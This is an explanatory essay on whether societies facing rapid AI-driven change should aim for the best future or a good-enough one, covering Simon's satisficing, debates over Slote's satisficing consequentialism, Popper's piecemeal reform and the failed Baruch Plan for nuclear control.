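# Aiming for the best future or for a good enough one during rapid technological change

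## What it means to aim for good enough

Optimising means trying to find and take the best available option. Satisficing means setting a threshold for what counts as good enough and taking an option that meets it, without looking for the best. The American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), worked out the idea to describe how people and firms choose when their knowledge is limited. Philosophers, policy analysts and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since asked whether whole societies should choose this way. The question is most pressing when technology changes society faster than people can study the consequences. Humanity could then try to identify the best course and pursue it, or settle for avoiding serious mistakes and acting carefully.

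A slowly changing society can put this choice off, because it can try an arrangement, watch the results for a generation and replace whatever works badly. Faster change leaves people less time to compare options and less feedback from earlier decisions. It also brings more decisions at once, some of them irreversible.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon by mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

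Human thought and learning would not speed up along with technology, and neither would institutions with fixed calendars, so the same history would not simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent situation in which technology advances at its normal pace for a century, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the 1962 negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

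MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring about such a decade. They estimate that if current trends hold until AI systems contribute as much research effort as humans do, the AI contribution will by then be growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research. The acceleration would be uneven, since mathematics can advance quickly while drug trials still take years. The forecast is also a minority view among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. MacAskill conceded in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they do not share many of his views. The thought experiment does not depend on the forecast being right, because it concerns what fast change would do to decisions, whenever it came.

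In the same interview, MacAskill asked what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, and admitted that he had "no clue". This is a problem for an optimiser, who can hardly aim for the best future without some description of it. A satisficer doesn't need to know as much, but still needs a threshold and a way to recognise an option that meets it.

### Simon's satisficing

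The economists of Simon's day worked with an imaginary "economic man" who knows his options, can rank every result against every other, and can calculate which option comes out highest. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when choices are complex. In chess, for example, a run of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal sequences, which is too many for a person to compare. Simon took two middle-game positions and looked for a line that led to a clearly won position, not necessarily the best one. He had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

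Simon's alternative combines a threshold, which he called an aspiration level, with a rule for when to stop searching. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, describes the procedure in three steps. The chooser sets a level, searches until an option meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, changes the level and searches again. Simon expected the level to rise when people find satisfactory options easily and to fall when they do not. A chooser can also respond to failure by keeping the level and widening the search. Simon did not name the procedure until 1956, in an article about an organism with very limited abilities that keeps itself alive by satisficing.

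The threshold can have several parts. Someone comparing jobs may want a tolerable salary, a tolerable climate and tolerable work, with no common scale for trading one against another. Simon treated group decisions the same way, with one payoff for each member, so an option is satisfactory only if it meets every member's threshold. The group then doesn't have to agree on a complete ranking of outcomes, which is attractive when the outcomes are whole societies. But there may be no option that meets every threshold, in which case someone has to lower theirs or the group has to think of a new option.

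### A search with numbers

A small example shows where a threshold can come from. Someone inspects options one at a time, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The value of an outcome is the worth of the option taken minus a fixed amount *c* for each option inspected. The searcher wants the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

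Suppose the best offer so far is worth *v*. Another look improves on it with probability 1 − *v*, and the improvement, when there is one, averages (1 − *v*)/2. The expected gain from looking again is therefore (1 − *v*)²/2. Looking again pays as long as this exceeds *c*, so the searcher should stop at the first option worth at least

*v* = 1 − √(2*c*).

In *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on deciding when to stop, Ferguson derives this rule for any *c* up to 1/2. Above that, further looking isn't worth it, so the searcher should take the first option. He also shows that the rule is the same when the searcher can go back to earlier options, because the threshold never changes and an option that fell short once will always fall short.

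At *c* = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One option in five meets it, so the search takes five looks on average. At *c* = 0.08 the threshold falls to 0.6, and the search takes two and a half looks on average. The table gives results for these and other thresholds.

| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average worth of the option taken | Net result at *c* = 0.02 | Net result at *c* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
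| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | **0.60** |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.0 | −7.0 |

The higher the search cost, the lower the threshold should be. The table shows that aiming too high can hurt much more than aiming too low. At the higher cost, a searcher who settles for 0.5 does almost as well as the best policy, while one who insists on 0.9 loses three quarters of the available value. Holding out for 0.99 leaves the searcher worse off than not searching at all, even at the lower cost.

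If rapid change increases what is lost with each month of deliberation, this reasoning supports settling sooner. But rapid change may not increase that loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI advisers might help significantly with decisions, which would reduce the time and effort needed to examine each option. They still expect the speed of human brains and the pace of institutions to slow decisions down.

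The example also assumes that the searcher knows exactly how likely each value of the next option is. In an appendix, Simon worked out a similar rule for someone selling a house. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and continuing optimally. To calculate it, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of later offers. Simon thought a real seller would do something cruder, starting with a high price and adjusting it as offers came in. Artinger and colleagues report that nearly all the dealers in a study of the online used-car market also started high, then cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sold.

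A society facing a new technology is often in deep uncertainty, where people can list the possible futures but cannot give them reliable probabilities, or cannot even complete the list. Simon tried a problem of roughly this sort on students and friends. One option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could compute the odds. They disliked that option, but they were also extremely reluctant to stay within the choices he had given them, and kept trying to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising where people know the probabilities, but can do better than far more complex strategies where nobody can determine the best option. How well a simple rule does depends on how well it fits its surroundings.

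The example also leaves out disasters, since no option is worth less than 0 and looking is safe. Suppose one look in a thousand causes an accident with a loss of 60. The expected loss from each look then rises from 0.02 to 0.08, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Averaging the accident into each look this way makes sense only if the searcher can absorb the loss and keep searching. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, ends the search. So does lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Lock-in could happen without anyone having judged the result good enough.

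### Satisficing as a method and as an aim

The searcher who stops at 0.8 wants as much as she can get. She stops because, on average, she would lose more by searching further than she would gain. Satisficing is her method, and an optimiser can use it whenever searching takes time or other resources. Artinger and colleagues point out that optimal search rules often take this form, even when the goal is to find the single best option. In the "secretary problem", for example, a chooser sees candidates one at a time in random order, cannot call anyone back, and wants the best of them all. The best strategy is to pass over roughly the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of those.

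Someone can also hold satisficing as an aim, which means accepting a good enough option even when a better one is available and searching takes no effort. If a good option and a better one are equally easy to get, an optimiser who was using a threshold to save effort takes the better one, while someone who aims for good enough may take either.

Simon faced this test as an objection. The house seller in his example regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory, yet a rational seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answered that offers may arrive one after another, in which case the seller never has both at once. He added that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Neither answer recommends taking $16,000 when $25,000 is also available, and in his appendix a seller who receives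 several acceptable offers on one day takes the highest. Simon was defending a method of choosing, whereas the philosopher Michael Slote later defended accepting less than the best as an aim, which is open to moral objections that don't apply to the method.

Simon's chooser is still not an optimiser, even about how long to search. He wrote that one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence if people knew what searching required, but his central argument was that they generally do not know. A threshold can therefore be a sensible method for someone who has never calculated it and could not.

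Deliberating about humanity's future can take so much time and effort that it is better to stop and act. That is no reason to turn down a better future that comes within reach, or to give up looking once looking becomes easy again. People who satisfice as a method should therefore prefer, among the options that are good enough now, those that leave room for improvement. People who satisfice as an aim have no such reason to prefer them once an option has met their threshold, unless the threshold itself requires that room.

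### Maximising the chance of good enough

A rule can set a threshold for outcomes and still maximise the probability of meeting it. Simon (1953), in an earlier draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, let the chooser apply a threshold to every outcome an option might lead to, to the option's expected value, or to the probability of a bad result. In the last case, any option with a low enough probability would do. Artinger and colleagues describe a 1968 model by the economist Karl Borch in which the decision maker counts any solvent outcome as good enough, but instead picks the course of action most likely to avoid bankruptcy.

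*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing for cases where nobody can meaningfully specify probabilities. This means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. Similarly, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, humanity should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe.

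Such rules can lead to different choices than maximising expected value would, and those choices depend heavily on where the threshold lies. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of one worth nothing. Plan B has a 95% chance of a future worth 60 and a 5% chance of one worth nothing. Plan A has the higher expected value, 80 against 57. But if the threshold is 50, plan B is more likely to lead to a good enough future, so someone maximising that chance will choose it. If the threshold is 70, plan B can never meet it, so the same person will choose plan A.

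## Slote's case for accepting less than the best

Consequentialists hold that only the goodness of an act's results makes it right or wrong. Most add that an act is right only if nothing else the agent could do would have better results. In "Satisficing Consequentialism" (1984), the American philosopher Michael Slote dropped that requirement and argued that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even when the agent could have done better. Slote took the idea from Simon, but Simon treated accepting a good enough option as a method of choosing, while Slote treated good enough results as the aim.

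Slote wanted a morality closer to common sense. Slater (2023) points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that under maximising consequentialism it is wrong to go to the cinema or buy a spare pair of shoes, because the time or money could do more good elsewhere. A lower standard permits such things and leaves room for acts that go beyond duty, which cannot exist if duty requires the best. But Spencer Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that the lower standard is no less demanding.

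### The hotel manager and the free snack

In one of Slote's examples, a hotel manager takes in travellers whose car has broken down. She goes through the list of empty rooms until she finds a decent one that suits them, and gives it to them without checking whether a better one is free. Slote thinks she has acted well, and most people would agree.

The example doesn't settle much, though, because an optimiser might also stop early to save trouble. To test satisficing as an aim, suppose the keys to two empty rooms are already on her desk, she knows which room is nicer, and nobody else needs either. If morality requires only a good enough outcome, she is allowed to hand over the key to the worse room.

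Slote gives another example that doesn't involve a search. Someone has had a good lunch and is no longer hungry, though he would still enjoy a chocolate bar or a soft drink. Both are close by and free, but he turns them down because he is fine as he is. Slote also describes a fairy-tale hero who can have whatever he wishes for and asks only for a pot of gold. In his Tanner Lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, he conceded that his views must "at first seem bizarre and implausible" when set against the whole philosophical tradition. He still held that people can rationally reject what is better for themselves in favour of what is good enough.

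### Pettit's demand for a reason

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the same 1984 publication. He objected to knowingly choosing a worse option when a better one is just as easy to get. He did not object to people settling for the best option they know of when they cannot know them all.

1. The satisficer believes that one of her two options is better than the other.
2. Taking the worse option saves her nothing.
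3. To choose one option over another rationally, she needs a reason that favours it over the other.
4. "It is good enough" is no such reason, because the better option is good enough too.
5. So she cannot rationally choose the worse option.

A defender of Slote has to reject the third premise. The man who skips the chocolate is content, and perhaps that is reason enough to prefer staying as he is to having a little more pleasure. Many people do think this way about small pleasures. But this reply has a problem whether or not he values moderation for its own sake. If he does, skipping the chocolate may be his best option once he counts everything he values, in which case he is still optimising. If he doesn't, he has a reason to eat the chocolate and no reason to skip it.

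The reply is even weaker when someone else bears the loss. The man with the chocolate gives up only his own pleasure, but the manager with two keys leaves the travellers less comfortable. They could fairly ask her why, and telling them that their room is good enough would not answer the question.

### Shooting Bob and spoiling the doses

Tim Mulgan (1993) argued that the moral side of Slote's view faces a dilemma. If a test for "good enough" doesn't permit people to do less than the best in a wide range of everyday cases, the theory is about as demanding as the one it was supposed to replace. If it does, it will also permit acts that nearly everyone finds abhorrent.

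Mulgan later illustrated this with a runaway trolley case, which Slater retells. Ten people are on board and heading for a cliff. An onlooker could stop the trolley by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls in front of it. Either would save the ten, but shooting Bob would kill him, for a net gain of nine lives. Slote had suggested that some percentage of the best result might count as good enough. If that figure is 90%, a net gain of nine lives is good enough, so the onlooker is permitted to shoot Bob even though she could use the sandbag instead.

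Critics have long objected that maximising consequentialism can also require murder, for instance when a surgeon could save five patients with one person's organs. The maximiser can at least answer that the murder would have the best results. Slater observes that the satisficer cannot give this defence, because by her own reckoning a better option was available.

Ben Bradley (2006) raised the related objection that satisficing consequentialism lets people go out of their way to prevent good. Suppose that a clinic will cure 1,000 patients tomorrow if nobody interferes, and that curing 900 would be good enough. Ruth, who has no part in the work, could stay at home tonight or spend an hour breaking in and spoiling 100 of the doses.

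| What Ruth does | Effort | Patients cured | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | None | 1,000 | Yes |
| Spoils 100 doses | One hour | 900 | Yes |

If an act is permissible whenever its results are good enough, and the results of the break-in are good enough, then Ruth may break in. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. At a threshold of 990 she may still spoil ten doses, and any threshold below 1,000 permits some sabotage. The appeal to demandingness also fails, because the better option is to stay at home and do nothing.

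The trouble comes from judging an act only by the level of its results. A doctor who works all night to cure 900 people and a saboteur who cuts the number cured from 1,000 to 900 leave the world in the same state, so the theory treats them alike.

### Hurka's two thresholds

Slote uses "good enough" in two senses, which Thomas Hurka distinguished in *Two kinds of satisficing* (1990). In the absolute-level sense, an outcome is good enough if it is above some fixed level of goodness. In the comparative sense, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about.

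The readings can support opposite choices. Suppose the absolute threshold is 50, and the comparative standard requires people to achieve at least 80% of the largest improvement they can make.

| Value now | Best reachable | Absolute level requires | Comparative standard requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 54 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 92 |

In the first row, no action can reach the threshold, so the absolute-level satisficer must do all she can, as a maximiser would. In the last row, she has already passed the threshold and need not do anything, although a large improvement is possible. The comparative satisficer may forgo part of the improvement in the first row, where things are worst, but must do most of what she can in the last row.

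Ruth's break-in passes both tests if the comparative standard requires 90% of the possible improvement over the present, when nobody has yet been cured. A comparative satisficer could instead measure improvement against what would happen if Ruth did nothing. That rules out the break-in, which makes things worse than doing nothing would. But it still permits shooting Bob, because that achieves 90% of the possible improvement over doing nothing.

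Hurka returned to the subject in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), asking which good is at stake. If it is happiness or contentment, he finds the absolute level attractive. On that view, people have a duty to help someone who is miserable, but no duty to make a contented person ecstatic. He rejects the comparative standard for such goods because it would let someone relieve only a reasonable share of a person's pain even when they could relieve all of it without any sacrifice.

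Achievement and knowledge seem different to Hurka. A Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and Hurka finds it implausible that their duty to develop their talents would end there. He notes that Slote's own examples all concern pleasures and satisfactions. He claims only that intuition tends to support this distinction, and allows that one could combine either rule with either kind of value.

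### Chappell's repair

In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell tries to rescue the theory by defining its threshold in terms of effort. He argues that people may do less than the best only when doing the best would take too much effort. He therefore limits the effort that people are morally required to make, and requires them to do as much good as they can within that limit. Anyone who chooses to exceed it must do as much good as possible at that higher level of effort.

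In symbols, let *u*(A) be the value of an act's results, *w*(A) the willpower it takes, and *X* the ceiling. Act A is permissible if and only if

*u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) for every available act B with *w*(B) ≤ max(*X*, *w*(A)).

Chappell measures a burden by the willpower it requires, not by the money or comfort lost. He imagines someone who could donate a large part of her savings but has never considered doing so. He then imagines that she has set up the donation while sleepwalking, has grown used to the idea in her dreams, and only has to refrain from cancelling it. She would lose the same amount either way, but the second demand seems easier to meet, so Chappell concludes that difficulty is the better measure of a burden.

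The ceiling depends on how much effort a person must be willing to make to count as adequately concerned about others. A selfish person needs more effort to behave decently, so her ceiling is higher. If she becomes kinder and behaving decently takes a quarter of the willpower it used to, her ceiling falls to a quarter of its previous level.

Chappell's theory escapes Bradley's objection, because under this rule Ruth may not break into the clinic. Staying at home takes no effort and cures 100 more patients, so the break-in fails the test whatever the ceiling is. Suppose instead that Ruth hates the patients so much that she would need 20 units of willpower to stay away. Chappell replies that nobody with adequate concern for others would act on such hatred, so her ceiling is at least 20 and she has to restrain herself.

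Chappell's view escapes the objection by giving up the most distinctive part of Slote's. The manager with two keys on her desk must hand over the better one, because doing so takes no more effort. She may stop partway down the list only if going on would ask too much of her. Like Pettit, Chappell requires a good reason for choosing any worse outcome, and the only one he accepts is a burden on the agent. He also thinks maximising gives the right account of what people have most reason to do, and his threshold marks the point below which they deserve blame.

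Slater found a problem with Chappell's rule. Suppose someone could save children from a collapsing building only by letting it crush her arms. The sacrifice is so great that she is permitted to do nothing. If she does step in, she can save one child, or save two with very slightly more effort, because the second child has a cold that she would rather not catch. Chappell's rule compares saving one child only with acts that take no more effort than that, so it permits her to leave the second child to die. If Slater replaces the less effortful rescue with a murder, the rule permits the murder too.

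Chappell had said that his ceiling should rule out doing a little good when slightly more effort would do a great deal. Raising the ceiling doesn't solve this case, because a ceiling high enough to require saving both children would also require her to give up her arms in the first place.

The obvious fix is to compare each act with others that take roughly the same effort. Slater considers a donor who finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard to give, but £100 harder. A gift of £50 saves one child, each further pound adds some small benefit, and £100 saves two children. If the donor makes the comparison once, then under this rule she should give £99, even though one more pound would save a second child. If she has to repeat the comparison from each new amount, she may have to give a little more each time, until the demands become as extreme as the ones Slote wanted to avoid.

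Another option is to ask how much extra good each extra unit of effort would do. *When Enough Is Not Enough* makes a similar proposal, replacing the thresholds of Slote and Chappell with a minimum ratio of good done to burden borne. Slater thinks marginal ratios handle most of his cases, but not a variation on the case of Bob. In this version, the onlooker would lose her legs reaching either the sandbag or the gun, so she is permitted to do nothing. She also hates Bob so much that walking away from the gun towards the sandbag would take an enormous effort. The ratio for choosing the sandbag is therefore low, and the theory permits her to murder Bob because she hates him. The case is far-fetched, and a defender could accept the verdict, but it would be an odd conclusion for a theory meant to agree with common sense.

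### From one person to humanity

The best argument for letting individuals do less than they could is that morality shouldn't take over their lives, but this argument is much weaker when the agent is humanity as a whole. A donor bears a burden so that strangers can benefit. When humanity works towards a better future, its present and future members bear the burdens and also receive the benefits, and a full account of how good that future is already includes those burdens. Chappell's measure doesn't transfer easily either, because humanity has no single will that could be exhausted.

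Individual people still have limits, and one generation might have to sacrifice a lot for later ones, which is a reason to cap what anyone has to give. On Chappell's reasoning, people should still do as much good as they can under that cap, so the cap gives them no reason to stop once the future is good enough.

Slote's man with the chocolate is a poor model for decisions about a society's future, because he chooses only for himself. People who shape that future choose for others, many of them not yet born, so they are more like the manager with two keys. Bradley's objection also applies. Suppose a society has passed its threshold and would keep improving if nobody interfered. An absolute threshold would still permit its leaders to lock in the present arrangements, as in Ruth's break-in but on a far larger scale.

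Hurka's distinctions also apply to Bostrom's OK outcome, which is defined by an absolute level, regardless of how much better things could have been. A future in which everyone lives a contented life may leave little to complain about if contentment is what matters, but it could fall far short if discovery and achievement matter as well. People who disagree about whether a good enough future is acceptable may therefore be disagreeing about what makes a future good.

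Such disagreement is a more promising reason for caution. A single person may know fairly well what she wants, but humanity has many incompatible ideas of the best future. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the problem within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. Someone who maximises one thing will give up anything else to get more of it. Effective altruists are unsure what to maximise and disagree about it, so a determined maximiser is likely to sacrifice something that matters.

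Karnofsky thought that the movement had mostly avoided the danger because its members don't really maximise. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, disagreed. He thought that effective altruism doesn't require maximising, and that a maximising outlook had already done substantial damage. He said it would be wonderful if a quarter of college students aimed to give 1% of their income to effective charities, but feared that the movement was driving such people away by treating anyone who only donated, or who worked on climate change, as an outsider. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. Karnofsky afterwards wrote that he would now make the reassuring part of his argument less reassuring.

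An optimiser can accept the whole warning and reply that it is a reason to optimise carefully rather than to aim lower. Suppose a society thinks there is a 60% chance that only contentment matters and a 40% chance that only achievement does. One plan scores 100 for contentment and 0 for achievement, and another scores 80 for each. If the society acted only on its more probable view, it would pick the first plan, even though that plan has an expected value of 60 and the second is worth 80 whichever view is right. A careful optimiser takes both views into account and picks the second. They would also switch to a third plan that scored 90 for each and had no added drawbacks, while someone satisfied with 80 would have no reason to.

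The reply works as long as people can attach probabilities to moral views and measure contentment and achievement on one scale. Often they cannot, and then the optimiser has no way to calculate which option is best. Simon's method for groups, which looks for a plan that meets every member's threshold, needs neither the probabilities nor the single scale. But people can set their thresholds so high that only their own favourite future passes, which returns the group to arguing about what is best.

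## Popper's piecemeal reform and the attempt to control nuclear weapons

People who can't agree on the best future may still agree on what is worst about the present. The philosopher Karl Popper based a theory of political reform on this hope in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote during the Second World War. He contrasted the utopian engineer, who designs an ideal society and rebuilds the existing one to match it, with the piecemeal engineer, who finds the most urgent evils, tackles them one at a time and corrects errors along the way.

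In *Ideal and reality in society*, an earlier lecture on the same contrast, Popper (1940) began with the case for utopian engineering, which he called "convincing and attractive" and thought all the more dangerous because of its appeal. According to this argument, rational action needs an aim, and nobody can tell whether reaching an intermediate aim helps without knowing the final one. A society should therefore settle what its ideal state is before it takes any political action.

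### Why Popper preferred small repairs

His first reason is that people can agree more easily about existing suffering than about an ideal society. People who suffer from poverty or disease can report it themselves, and others can hardly claim that they would want to change places with them. Nobody has experienced an ideal society, so nobody can report on one. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper added that science cannot choose between two ultimate ends. If two groups of utopians want different ideal societies and argument does not settle the matter, each has to win the other over or crush it.

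Small reforms also make errors easier to find. A plan for health insurance or arbitration courts covers one institution, so if it goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the plan. If a government changes its taxes, schools and courts in the same year and unemployment rises, it will struggle to tell which change was responsible. Utopians objected that an experiment on one village teaches little about a modern society. Popper agreed, but argued that a new tax or a new kind of insurance is an experiment under real conditions, carried out without remaking the rest of society. He added that engineers can design a whole factory on paper only because they and their predecessors have already made so many mistakes with smaller things.

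His remaining reason is that large plans suppress criticism. Rebuilding a society takes decades and inconveniences many people, so the planners need strong central power and have to ignore many complaints, including some that would have shown them the plan was failing. Ideals also change over those decades. The planners' successors may want a different society, and the sacrifices made so far may have moved everyone further from it.

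Popper concluded that people must be satisfied with making life "a little less terrible and a little less unjust" in each generation. This resembles satisficing, but Popper sets no threshold at which the work is finished. Once reformers have dealt with the worst evil, they turn to the next. They may have an ideal society in mind, as long as they don't force it on everyone else.

Popper did set a limit on what politics should aim for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar appeal to make a happy person happier. He thought governments should reduce misery and leave happiness to private effort. This is close to the absolute threshold that Hurka found attractive for happiness, and it raises the same doubt about knowledge and achievement, since a society could neglect both without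 making anyone miserable.

It is also unclear how large a reform can be and still count as piecemeal. Popper recommended a guaranteed minimum income, and saw no reason why an international court and police force should fail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote *The Open Society*, though he later firmly opposed Soviet communism. If Popper could misjudge such a large attempt to remake a society, the label alone is a poor guide. It is more useful to ask whether a reform targets a concrete evil, whether people can object to it, and whether they can undo it.

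### Muddling through and protopia

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar position by thinking about the daily work of officials. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. To be comprehensive, the administrator would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and calculate how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then compare all possible policies, including abolishing markets and abolishing all public controls, and choose the one that scored highest.

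Lindblom's alternative is to aim for steady prices, consider one or two other goals and ignore the rest for now. The administrator compares a few policies and picks one, choosing between values at the same time. He expects only partial success, so he expects to keep repeating these steps as conditions change. Lindblom considered the comprehensive method impossible for complex problems. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that this criticism had held up well.

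Muddling through doesn't require anyone to start with the worst evils. An administrator can spend a career making small improvements to a policy that matters little, while nobody has yet set up a department to deal with a much larger problem.

Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, named gradual improvement "protopia" in *Protopia*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. A protopia is a state slightly better than yesterday's, with as many new problems as new benefits. Kelly expects civilisation to move in this direction and hopes people will find modest improvements thrilling enough to aim for. He offers no procedure for deciding which problem to solve first.

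### Does reform need an ideal?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can recognise progress without knowing where they are going, which Popper's utopian denied. People can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. In the same way, they can see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just even if they disagree about what perfect justice would be.

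The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010) that reformers choose routes as well as compare heights. Reformers who want to reach the highest peak may move away from it by climbing the nearest hill.

Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, observes that this picture of mountains has deeply shaped the debate. The picture would fit poorly if each institution could be improved separately, because every improvement would then also be a step towards the best society. Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, explains why there may be several peaks. Institutions interact, so how much good each one does depends on the others.

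Suppose a city can change how closely people live together and how they travel. The table gives the quality of life under each combination, from 0 to 100.

| | Cars | Buses | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread out** | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| **Medium density** | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| **Dense** | 30 | 70 | **100** |

The city starts at medium density with cars, which has a value of 50. It changes one thing at a time, by one step, and keeps a change only if life improves. Buses would lower the value to 45 and denser building to 30, but spreading out would raise it to 60, so the city spreads out. It then stops, because both changes now available would make life worse. The best combination was three steps away at the start and is now four.

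Sen is right that the residents could tell that 60 was better than 50 without knowing about the 100, but Simmons is also right that the improvement led them away from the best arrangement. To reach it now, they would have to go back through 50 and down to 45 before things improved. They could have avoided this at the start by building more densely and introducing buses together, which would have taken them straight from 50 to 70. But Popper had a good reason for changing one institution at a time, because if both changes had been made together and the result had been bad, the residents would not have known which one was at fault.

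Real residents also would not have all the numbers in the table. They would know their own arrangement well and the neighbouring ones fairly well, but they could only guess at the 100 in the far corner. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that societies therefore face what he called "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes this as a choice between fairly certain local improvements, which may be large, and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal.

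How confident the residents need to be depends on what happens if they are wrong. Suppose the distant arrangement is worth 100 with probability *p* and is otherwise worth 40. Moving there has an expected value of 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which exceeds 60 if *p* is above one third. If a mistake would leave them with 0, *p* has to be above 60%. Both figures leave out the bad years on the way. If the residents could return to 60 with little loss after discovering a mistake, a much smaller probability would justify trying.

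According to the Niskanen Center's *political idealism leads us astray*, reformers can "just go up", improving on present conditions, or they can do clear and immediate moral harm and bet that later benefits will make up for it. The essay, written by someone once guided by the ideal of a stateless society, argues that people who make such bets are probably wrong about their ideal, however confident they feel.

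A nearby improvement sometimes lies on the way to a better society, so we don't always have to choose between them. People who fix one injustice also often learn what a fuller justice would require. When the two do conflict, much depends on what counts as good enough. If society is at 60, a satisficer whose threshold is 55 is content, but one whose threshold is 80 is stuck. Piecemeal reform is therefore an unreliable way to find the best society. Its main attraction is that its steps are small enough for society to survive the ones that turn out to be mistakes.

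### The Baruch Plan

Some mistakes can be fatal even when they are small. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper warned that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation, perhaps within ten years of the war's end. By then, governments had already faced a version of Gaus's choice, between trying to remove the danger completely and reducing it a little at a time.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with a complete plan for controlling nuclear weapons. He told its members they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

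*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan to a report drafted that spring by a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group assumed that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so it proposed an international authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every activity with a military use. States could keep their power plants, which would run on fuel the authority had made useless for weapons. The authority would spread its own plants across many countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in phases.

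Baruch made the proposal tougher by adding swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and by barring countries from using their Security Council vetoes on atomic matters. His version also returned mining and refining to private companies. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little in the early stages and could still pull out without losing much.

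The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time, within three months of a treaty coming into force. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each government was asking the other to take the first irreversible step. The Soviet Union could not have made its rivals forget what a survey revealed, and the United States would have lost its monopoly before it knew whether the controls worked. Ten members of the commission supported Baruch's plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

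Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had in the scheme, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The world's stock of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

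The Baruch Plan falls partly on each side of Popper's contrast. It dealt with one concrete evil, as he recommended, and needed the sort of international institution he supported. But rival states would have had to rely on an authority unlike any that had ever existed. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the plan also contained a basic technical error, because it required treating nuclear fuel in a way that people then thought was possible but isn't. A small trial might have exposed the mistake before anyone's security depended on it.

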